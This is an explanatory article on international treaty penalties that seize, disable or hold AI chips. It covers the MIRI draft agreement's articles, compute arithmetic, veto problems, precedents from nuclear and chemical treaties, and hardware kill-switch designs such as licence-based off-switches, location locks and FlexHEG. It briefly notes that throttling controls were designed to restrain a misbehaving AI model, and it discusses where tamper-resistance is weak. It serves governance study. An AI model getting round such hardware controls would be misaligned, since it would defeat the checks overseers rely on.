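# Seizing, disabling or holding AI chips as a penalty for breaking a treaty

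## What the penalty is and what it would apply to

Several researchers have proposed international treaties to halt or cap the training of the most powerful AI systems. Training depends on specialised computer chips, so the proposals rely largely on counting those chips, checking how their owners use them, and limiting how many anyone may keep outside supervised buildings. If a state broke such a treaty, an outside body might switch off some or all of its chips, take them away, or hold them in a facility under international supervision.

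No AI treaty with such a penalty is known to be in force, so the idea exists mainly in draft texts. The most detailed draft is an example agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. The agreement is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### AI chips, and why treaties count them

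An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are the best known, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

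Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings again and again until the model performs well. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, or FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard reference chip, can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. If it sustained half that speed, one H100 would need almost 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and a hundred thousand would need about two months. The chips would also need to be close together in a data centre, because each handles a share of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others over very fast links.

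The same arithmetic gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need for three sizes of run:

| Training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1 week | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 990 years | 16 years | 2 months |

These figures are rough, and real clusters often run at less than half their peak speed. Still, the figures explain the thresholds in the MIRI draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A group at that limit would need about two years to complete a prohibited run. Sixteen H100s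 cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, not a count of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so seven would exceed the limit of 16. The unit is based on specifications, so two chips with the same rating can perform differently in practice.

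*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual case for regulating hardware rather than data or algorithms: computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can deny someone chips; and quantifiable. Software has none of these properties to the same degree, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Hardware is also easier to control because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

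Any penalty that consists of taking chips becomes weaker over time, because the amount of computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a threefold drop each year, and conclude that the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same pace unless the treaty also restricted research.

### Disabling, seizure, custody and destruction

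Disabling makes chips unusable where they are, temporarily or permanently. For example, a chip might need a new cryptographic permission every month to run. If the issuer withholds the permission, the chip stops working without anyone having to enter the building.

Seizure means taking physical control of chips without the owner's consent, as when police remove server racks from a data centre. If the violator hands the racks over because a treaty body has ordered it to, the better word is relinquishment.

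Custody means holding chips in a supervised facility, though the owner may keep legal title to them. For example, inspectors might lock a company's chips in a sealed hall while the company still lists them as assets. Destruction could mean feeding the circuit boards into an industrial shredder while observers check the serial numbers against a list.

A treaty body could use several of these measures in turn, for example by disabling chips on the first day and collecting them a month later. Each has a different weakness. A disabled chip stays with the violator, whose engineers have time to try to restore it. Seizure requires either cooperation or force. Chips in custody can be lawfully returned to their owner, but the state where they are stored can also break the seals and take them. Destruction avoids these risks, but it cannot be undone if the finding of a breach turns out to be wrong.

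The MIRI draft requires even compliant states to consolidate their larger clusters into monitored facilities, where the chips keep doing permitted work. Moving a violator's hidden chips into such a facility would therefore only put the violator in the same position as compliant states. Custody becomes a penalty when it leaves the violator worse off than them, for instance because the chips stay powered down or leave the country.

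### What the penalty is for

Proposals to take a violator's chips tend to conflate three aims: punishing the breach, restoring compliance, and removing the capacity to breach again. These aims would justify taking very different numbers of chips from, for example, a state that keeps 500,000 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities and is caught training a prohibited model on a hidden cluster of 10,000 more.

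If the aim is to restore compliance, the penalty applies to the 10,000 hidden chips. The state has to stop the training run, declare the cluster and let inspectors in. It might be enough to disable the chips until inspectors are satisfied that it has done so, and the chips might never leave the country. The prospect of getting them back gives the state a reason to cooperate.

A penalty meant as punishment would depend on how serious the breach was, with the number of chips involved only a starting point. A state that expects to lose just its hidden cluster if caught, and to keep the benefits if not, may well decide to take the risk. To deter a state with a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, the treaty would have to take more than that, for example 50,000 for two years. The term would be fixed in advance and would not be shortened even if the state began complying in the first week. A fine or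 a trade sanction might work as well as taking chips.

Even a temporary loss of chips permanently reduces their value to the owner, because AI hardware becomes outdated quickly. An Epoch AI overview finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, so by the time an owner gets a chip back after 2.5 years, the same performance is available for about half the chip's original price. The overview also gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, so a long suspension can take up most of the period in which a chip is used to train frontier models.

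Removing capacity turns the calculation round, because what matters is the number of chips the state has left. The relevant quantity is breakout time: how long a state would need, from the moment it decided to ignore the treaty, to complete a dangerous training run. If the run takes C operations, each chip sustains s operations a second, and other states want at least T seconds in which to respond, the violator may keep at most

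N = C ÷ (s × T)

chips. Take a run the size of Grok 4's, a warning time of one year and the H100 at half speed. N is then about 16,000. The imaginary state would have to give up roughly 97% of its 510,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of which it had used lawfully. If the run to be prevented is one of 10²⁴ FLOP, the line that the MIRI draft draws, N falls to about 32.

There is no natural date for returning these chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16,000 would have to shrink to about 5,000 after one year and 1,800 after two. The treaty body would also have to keep new chips out, because a state that could replace its chips would lose only time and money. Scher and colleagues consider a worldwide version of this measure. They acknowledge that breakout may be quick while chips exist, and that decommissioning the world's chips and the factories that make them might extend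 it to a decade or more. They decided against this to preserve the safe uses of existing AI, and rely instead on verification and the will to enforce. Taking chips from a single violator would delay breakout by less, because the factories would still be running and other states would still have chips to sell or lose.

The aims also conflict. A promise to return the chips encourages a violator to comply, but returning them restores capacity that another treaty member may have wanted removed. The MIRI draft reflects more than one aim. According to MIRI, military or cyber action against a violator must end once the prohibited activity ends, which fits restoring compliance, but a state that withdraws from the agreement must not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence, whether or not it ever broke a rule. An order to relinquish hardware could serve any of the three purposes. Unless the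 order specifies which, nobody can determine how many chips are enough or when the measure should stop.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

The world's stock of AI chips was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Google owned around 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held through 2026, the stock is now somewhere near 50 million. All these figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and most of the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

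Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. Removing most of a violator's capacity would therefore be a far larger operation against the United States than against any other country.

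These estimates of Chinese ownership leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The gap between the low and high figures exceeds the capacity of most of the world's biggest data centres. This uncertainty would make it hard for a treaty body to establish how many chips a violator owns, which it must know before it can say how many remain after a penalty.

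The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in use by OpenAI at the end of 2025 and about 1.2 million by Anthropic. Both companies rented nearly all of these from cloud companies. Some data centres have several owners or serve as security for loans. A treaty would bind states, but taking the chips would harm the private firms that own, finance or use them, some of them foreign and most of them with no part in the breach.

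An H100 cost about $34,000 at its launch in 2022, and a working cluster also needs servers, networking, cooling and a building. When Epoch AI described the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, it had a capacity of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Chinese capacity seems to cost more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents in Inner Mongolia, or about $79,000 each. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. At New Carlisle's rate, a cluster of that size would cost over $70 billion.

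### Where things stand in December 2026

In April 2026 Ansari described international proposals to govern computing power as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Two agreements from the autumn have not changed that. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither is known to give anyone the power to disable or seize chips.

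Governments already restrict who may buy AI chips, and they seize some under domestic export law. The sales restrictions can affect transactions abroad. American export controls limited Huawei's access to TSMC in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI. But a state can ordinarily seize chips only within its own borders. The MIRI draft would need the United States and China, which together have most of the world's chips, to accept a power to seize chips across borders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

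## Giving a treaty body the power to take or disable chips

Lawfully disabling or seizing a violator's chips requires authority, which the MIRI draft provides in three articles. Article XI lets a governing council order a state that has broken the agreement to give up AI hardware. Article XII lets any member state seize or destroy chips on its own initiative to stop a dangerous project. Article XV obliges a state that leaves the agreement to give up all its large clusters.

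Technical studies of AI treaties tend not to cover this subject. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, excludes both the institution that would penalise violations and any conflict with national sovereignty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions to cyberattacks and technical enforcement, but treats the choice among them as an open problem.

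### An order to give up hardware

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by two bodies. The Executive Council would set policy, approve inspections and rule on breaches. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would track chips and coordinate monitoring under a Director-General appointed by the Council.

A case begins when one state notifies another of a concern and informs the Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, the complaining state can ask the Council to step in and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council then finds a violation, Article XI.3 lets it require extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend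 action under Article XII.

The draft's definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips, so an order could strip a whole data centre. The five-word relinquishment clause sets no quantity, deadline or recipient, and it leaves open whether the owner keeps title or ever gets the hardware back. It also doesn't require the order to be proportionate to the breach, so a state with one illegal cluster of 20 chips might have to hand over 20 chips or 20,000. Scher and colleagues mark several other subjects for later annexes, including how to destroy chips, but not relinquishment.

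### Seizure without a vote

Article XII of the draft lets a member state take "Protective Actions" against another member, a non-member or a private group. These actions are cyber sabotage, interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes on hardware or facilities. The state does not need the Council's approval, but it must have credible evidence that the target is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to.

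Proving that someone is trying to create superintelligence would normally be difficult, but Article II of the draft makes this much easier by counting any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits as such an attempt. Credible evidence of a single unauthorised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be enough. If a hidden cluster had not yet trained anything, the acting state would need some further evidence of intent.

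A Protective Action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state should normally first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It can skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large cluster can finish a prohibited run within hours or days, so almost any run in progress would qualify. The acting state must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

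The action has to end when the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its clusters, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has passed. These rules cover only the operation, so a state that had seized 50,000 chips would have to stop seizing more but would have no duty to return the ones it held or place them in custody. It could install them in its own monitored data centres.

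Members agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate, but non-members have made no such commitment. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far states may act pre-emptively. The Charter also prevails over other treaties where they conflict, so members could not make an illegal strike lawful by agreeing to it among themselves.

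The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can use Article XI.3 against the acting state, which could include ordering that state to give up its own hardware. This safeguard works only if the acting state has no seat on the Council.

### The veto

The Council can make active decisions only by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the CTB. No clause excludes a member from voting on its own case. The Council therefore cannot order the United States or China to relinquish any chips unless that country agrees.

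Suppose American intelligence found an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100s in China. China could block the case long before any penalty, because a challenge inspection also needs the Council's consensus. Even if the evidence were strong enough without an inspection, China could block the finding of a violation or the later order to relinquish the chips.

The United States would then have to act outside the Council. It could impose sanctions or tighten export controls. It could stop complying too, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as a possible response, but resuming prohibited training would start the race that the agreement is meant to prevent. It could also take a Protective Action. Seizing a cluster inside China would require an invasion, and a missile strike would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. Cyber sabotage is more plausible, but it would leave the hardware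 in China, where engineers could repair or replace it.

The veto could also protect other states, since the Council could not act against a close ally of the United States without American consent, or against a partner of China without Chinese consent. Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that about 82% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the two countries. If both could block relinquishment orders against themselves, such orders could reach at most about 18%, and some of that is in allied countries or belongs to American companies.

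Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement deliberately. They argue that any agreement needs both countries, that the rules should reflect who has power over AI, and that a small Council can respond quickly. Countries might never agree to create a Council with power over its own members' chips. A member might also choose not to use its veto. If China were caught with the hidden cluster, it might surrender the chips rather than face sabotage or the collapse of the agreement. The settlement would then take the form set out in Article XI, although the pressure on China would come from what the United States could do without the Council.

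Barring an accused member from voting could work if the Council had seven members, but while it has only two, the accuser would be the sole judge. Amending the agreement also requires consensus on the Council, so the United States and China would each have to agree to give up their veto.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related version of the draft with a different Council. This Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. It decides most questions by majority, including inspections and relinquishment, and no member has a veto. With every member present, eight of them could require the United States to hand over its chips.

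A majority vote would settle whether the order was valid, but the chips would still be in American buildings guarded by American police. In both versions, the inspected state must also approve the members of the inspection team, so it could delay a visit it could not veto. If the state ignored the order, the other members would again have to choose between sanctions and Article XII. The vote might still matter, because third countries would find it easier to justify sanctions after an adverse ruling, and a government that wanted to comply could point to a legal obligation. It is unclear whether the United States or China would sign such a treaty.

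A more radical design would avoid relinquishment by putting most of the world's frontier computing in a few sites under an international organisation from the start. The organisation could penalise a state by cutting off its access, first to the most advanced models and, in the gravest cases, to general computing capacity, with heavier penalties needing more votes. Member states would also hold off-switches that a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could trigger together. This would prevent any great power from shielding a project alone, but it would also expose each one to a shutdown by a minority of other states. The design also depends on states having already moved their chips out of national control. If a host state took over the hardware on its territory, cutting its access would have no effect, and the other states would have to use the off-switches or missiles.

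### Breach compared with withdrawal

A state may leave the MIRI agreement if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition found in many arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, either move all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, under control that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

| | Breach (Article XI) | Withdrawal (Article XV) |
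|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Council finds a violation | The state gives notice |
| Loss of hardware | At the Council's discretion | Automatic |
| Amount | Whatever the Council orders | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, plus chipmaking equipment |
| What happens to the hardware | Not specified | Goes abroad or becomes permanently inoperable |
| Position afterwards | Remains a member and may run its other chips under monitoring | Has no right to run large clusters |

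A state with 500,000 declared H100-equivalents and 10,000 hidden ones might lose only the hidden chips if the Council caught it. If the same state had obeyed every rule and then left, it would lose all 510,000. The penalties differ because a violator that remains a member is still subject to inspections, while a state that leaves is not. But this means a government that has lost faith in the agreement would do better to stay and cheat than to leave openly.

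Article XV also depends on the cooperation of the withdrawing state, which may have little reason to cooperate. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to ship its chips abroad first. The draft sets no timetable within the 12 months, so a state could keep its clusters until the last weeks. If it then refused to give them up, the remaining members could respond only with sanctions and Protective Actions.

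The terms are even weaker for a Council member such as the United States, which would remain on the Council during its notice period and could veto any proposed destination for its chips. If the estimates of the world's chip stock and its location are right, about 36 million H100-equivalents would have to leave the country or stop working, and no one could compel an operation of that size.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice but does not require a departing state to give up equipment. One warning is North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that not all states have recognised the withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's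 first nuclear test in 2006, but the weapons programme continued. Scher and colleagues also suggest ways to make leaving harder, such as mutual off-switches or moving key infrastructure to third countries, but do not include them in the draft.

### What the nuclear and chemical treaties allow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has had the power to reclaim equipment since its founding in 1957. Under Article XII of its Statute, if a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board of Governors may suspend assistance to it and call for the return of materials and equipment that the Agency or one of its members supplied. None of the Board's 35 members has a veto.

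In June 1994 the Board used its power to suspend assistance, stopping non-medical aid to North Korea, which was obstructing efforts to establish how much plutonium it had produced. Three days later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Agency. The Board is not known to have ever called for equipment to be returned.

The power to reclaim equipment also covers only what others supplied. North Korea's disputed plutonium came from a reactor it had built itself. A similar clause in an AI treaty could apply to chips a state had imported from other members, but not to those that Huawei designs and has made in China. The clause would have a firmer legal basis than the power in the MIRI draft, since the buyer could accept a right of return as a condition of sale, but it would become less useful as countries learned to make their own chips.

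Scher and colleagues cite Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for their list of penalties. The article's powers belong to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote, although they attribute them to the Executive Council, which can only recommend action. The Conference may suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures to other members, and refer grave cases to the United Nations. It cannot order a state to hand over equipment as a penalty.

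The Conference has used these powers against Syria. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, by 87 votes to 15. In November 2023 it recommended that members prevent transfers to Syria of certain chemicals and of equipment that could help make weapons. Both decisions passed over Syria's objections. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, Syria could have blocked them if it had held a Council seat. But neither decision removed anything from Syria. Referring a case to the Security Council brings back the great-power veto, which Russia and China used in February 2017 to block sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons.

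An order to relinquish chips would therefore go beyond the ordinary penalties of both treaties. States have accepted outside authority to remove their weapons equipment, as Iraq did after its defeat in 1991, but not through a routine dispute procedure.

### Other drafts for AI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit AI systems above the same 10²⁴ FLOP, but includes no power to take chips. States would themselves report large concentrations of hardware, and would report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council. They would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state could withdraw with six months' notice and keep its hardware. States would find this much easier to accept than the MIRI draft, but a state caught cheating could negotiate for as long as it liked.

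Unlike the MIRI draft, Miotti's draft would require each state to prepare an emergency plan for detecting and stopping a dangerous training run, ideally before the run crossed the limit, and to test the plan regularly. Testing matters because an order to stop does little good if the national authority doesn't know whom to call at the data centre or how long a shutdown takes. The plan would help most against a company that was breaking the law, but would do little against a government that was running the project itself.

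National penalties can also punish a company without reducing the country's computing capacity. *Local detours on a narrow path* reviews a proposal under which independent regulators could stop training runs, permanently revoke licences, prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases dissolve companies and auction their assets. In an auction, the chips would go to another buyer and the country's total capacity would stay the same. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests penalties that would act directly on the chips, including revoking computing licences and automatically deactivating chips. These would reduce capacity if the violator could not undo them.

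### How fast an order would have to be

An order to give up chips comes too late if the violator has already trained the model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. A prohibited run is a hundred times larger, so n chips would take

t = 7.3 days × 100 × 16 ÷ n = 11,680 ÷ n days.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 would take under three. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, which 100,000 H100s would cross in 17 minutes.

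The formula can also be turned round to show how large a cluster could complete a prohibited run within each of the draft's deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | H100s needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a site after the Council calls an inspection | 24 hours | 11,700 |
| Acknowledgement of a complaint | 36 hours | 7,800 |
| Explanation by the accused state | 5 days | 2,300 |
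| Explanation, then access to the site | 6 days | 1,900 |

At 2025 prices, 1,900 H100s would cost about $60 million. A state with that many could start training on the day it received a complaint and finish as the inspectors arrived six days later. The state would have more time if the Council didn't approve the inspection immediately, and the inspection itself, a ruling and the collection of the chips would add further delay. Training may take longer on a real cluster, but the run may also be half complete when the complaint comes.

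Taking the chips after a training run that broke the treaty would prevent only the next run. It would not undo the first, because the result of training is a file of numbers that the violator can copy and keep elsewhere.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the 10²⁴ limit has a safety margin. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected danger, given the algorithms of mid-2025, and estimated that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. Better algorithms have since reduced that margin, but a run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s would still be only a tenth complete after six days. Colossus 2 could in principle finish it in about four days, but under the agreement inspectors would always be present there. The draft's timetable is fast enough to stop a very large run on a hidden cluster of moderate size, but too slow for smaller runs or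 for a state that openly expels the inspectors from its biggest sites.

Fast training can also raise the risk of conflict. Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines short, hoping states would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. But if a rival's training run will finish in 28 hours, a government that believes the run is dangerous has a reason to strike before the acknowledgement is due at 36 hours.

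An interim freezing order could give it a reason to wait. Courts often freeze a bank account while they decide who owns the money. In the same way, a treaty body could order an operator to stop using certain chips while it investigates, without finding anyone guilty. Article XI contains no such order, but other parts of the MIRI draft come close:

- The CTB can pause a training run that it is monitoring if the model shows worrying capabilities. This would not help with a run that nobody has declared.
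- If the CTB cannot verify that hardware is free of prohibited activity, the operator must power it off and inspectors must confirm that it stays off. The CTB does not have to prove a breach.
- The Council may be able to deactivate chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance, if the chips have that feature.

A Council member could block all three, but another rule in the draft could be a model for getting round the veto. When delay would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change training limits and the definition of a covered cluster. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A freezing power could work the same way. The Director-General could order a halt to computing on a named cluster if there were credible evidence, and the accused state could veto an extension but not the initial period. The treaty would have to exempt that period from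 the Council's general veto over the CTB.

The main objection is that states would abuse this power. A rival could make a false complaint to shut down a competitor's services, and the owner and its customers would bear the cost. A 30-day freeze on 100,000 H100-equivalents would waste about $100 million of capital, at $50,000 each spread over four years. A shorter freeze would do less damage, and ten days might be enough for most investigations if investigators could get access to the site within 24 hours. The treaty could also cap the number of freezes, as the MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 per country per year.

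A partial freeze would be even less disruptive. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, and the draft already allows the CTB to restrict those connections. An order could therefore slow the connections and leave the chips running, so a company could keep serving its customers but not continue a large training run.

Even a well-designed freezing order depends on someone carrying it out. A company that wants to stay in business will probably power down its chips when its government tells it to, but a government that is hiding a cluster will not. The order would then take effect within hours only if someone could shut down the chips from outside the building.

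## How chips could be disabled from a distance

A treaty body could not rely on sending chips in a hidden cluster a command to stop, though this is the obvious way to disable them remotely. Cloud companies can do something similar when they suspend a customer's account because they control the machines, but here the violator would control the cables carrying the command and could disconnect them. A training run would continue after the disconnection because it needs no link to the outside world.

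*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead-man's switch, which works like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. The chip runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew its permission. An owner can block a signal that tells a chip to stop, but should not be able to forge one that lets it continue.

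If chips had a switch that stopped them from working without a current licence, the treaty body could disable them without finding them, even if they were in an unmarked warehouse. But law-abiding owners would have to keep renewing their licences for as long as they used their chips, and a failure in the licensing system could stop chips that had nothing to do with a breach.

### Petrie's embedded off-switch

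Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block works independently and goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random one-time number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret cryptographic key. The signed message is the licence.
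3. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine and matches the one-time number, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block controls reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another valid licence.

An owner can't use the same licence twice, because each request contains a new one-time number. The block needs only the authority's public key to check the signature, and the designer builds this key permanently into the circuit. A public key can't create signatures, so the chip holds no secret that would let its owner issue licences.

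Each block also does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as part of an addition or routing data from one area to another. If some blocks stop, the whole computation gives wrong results. An attacker usually needs to find only one security gap, but Petrie tries to design the chip so that anyone using it without a license would have to overcome most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

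The blocks would take up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 barely enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even if each block were four times larger, 10,000 of them would use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

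The practical difficulties are greater. A faulty block could stop a chip that its owner was entitled to use, and thousands of extra circuits would complicate the chip's layout. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, a tiny amount that may still worry operators who keep a data centre off the internet for security. The chip's designer would have to build the blocks in from the start.

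### Licensing through firmware

A quicker approach uses security features that some chips already have. The American think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a module that would block a data-centre chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device, and many chips accept it only if the manufacturer has signed it.

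In this design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. The chip records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence again, counts down the cycles as it runs, and halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an H100.

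Petrie thought in 2024 that a proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already seemed to have the necessary features. Chips already sold could also receive the update, whereas the embedded blocks cannot be added to them. However, the update gives weaker protection against an owner willing to tamper with the hardware.

If firmware enforces the licences, the authority may also have to make each one last longer. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's permanent memory, which might hold only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip has room for 100 entries and a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A chip could avoid this limit by sending a fresh random number with each request, as in the later design, but this would make the system more complicated.

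### Slowing a chip or tying it to a place

An expired licence could slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance, so the owner could still run small jobs and check that the machines work. But a hundred thousand H100s at that speed would do the work of 1,000, which is enough to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. To prevent this, the reduced speed would have to depend on the size of the cluster, or the chips would also have to lose the fast connections between them.

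Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, studied how to build a finer control by simulating an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricting parts of its memory system while it ran language models. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80% and required negligible extra circuitry. Some restrictions made the chip slower at processing prompts but barely affected its speed at generating answers, so a regulator could in principle target one type of work.

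Ma and colleagues designed these controls to restrain a misbehaving AI model, and they did not simulate training. If training slowed by the same 80%, a prohibited run that takes 28 hours on 10,000 H100s would take about six days. The delay could give investigators useful time, but it would be a weak penalty against a state with months to spare.

A location lock makes a chip stop or slow down unless a location check shows that it is in a permitted area. In the check, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within four milliseconds means that the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server.

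Location checks are much closer to use than remote locks. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen found in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) that such checks would be affordable and would help investigators find smuggled chips, but warned of significant shortcomings. Nvidia has privately told a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, a pending American bill, that it could build the checks, according to the sponsor (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, stresses that the checks would not create a kill switch.

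A location lock would work best against smuggling. If a state broke the treaty with chips in its own declared data centres, the chips would pass every check because they would be in their approved location. To disable them, the treaty body would have to withdraw permission for that location, for example by having its servers stop answering those chips, which would have the same effect as refusing a licence.

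### The FlexHEG enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can monitor the data and instructions that pass in and out. It could, for example, count the operations used to train a model and block a run that exceeded a limit.

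A FlexHEG could require a licence for only some uses. If a state lost its operating licences, its chips might fall back to a "baseline ruleset", a minimum of permitted uses that the authority could not withdraw. Hospitals could then keep running an approved diagnostic model on chips that could no longer train a new one. The chips might also remain usable in clusters too small to be dangerous. A mistake in the baseline would be hard to correct, because nobody could force the owner to install a new version.

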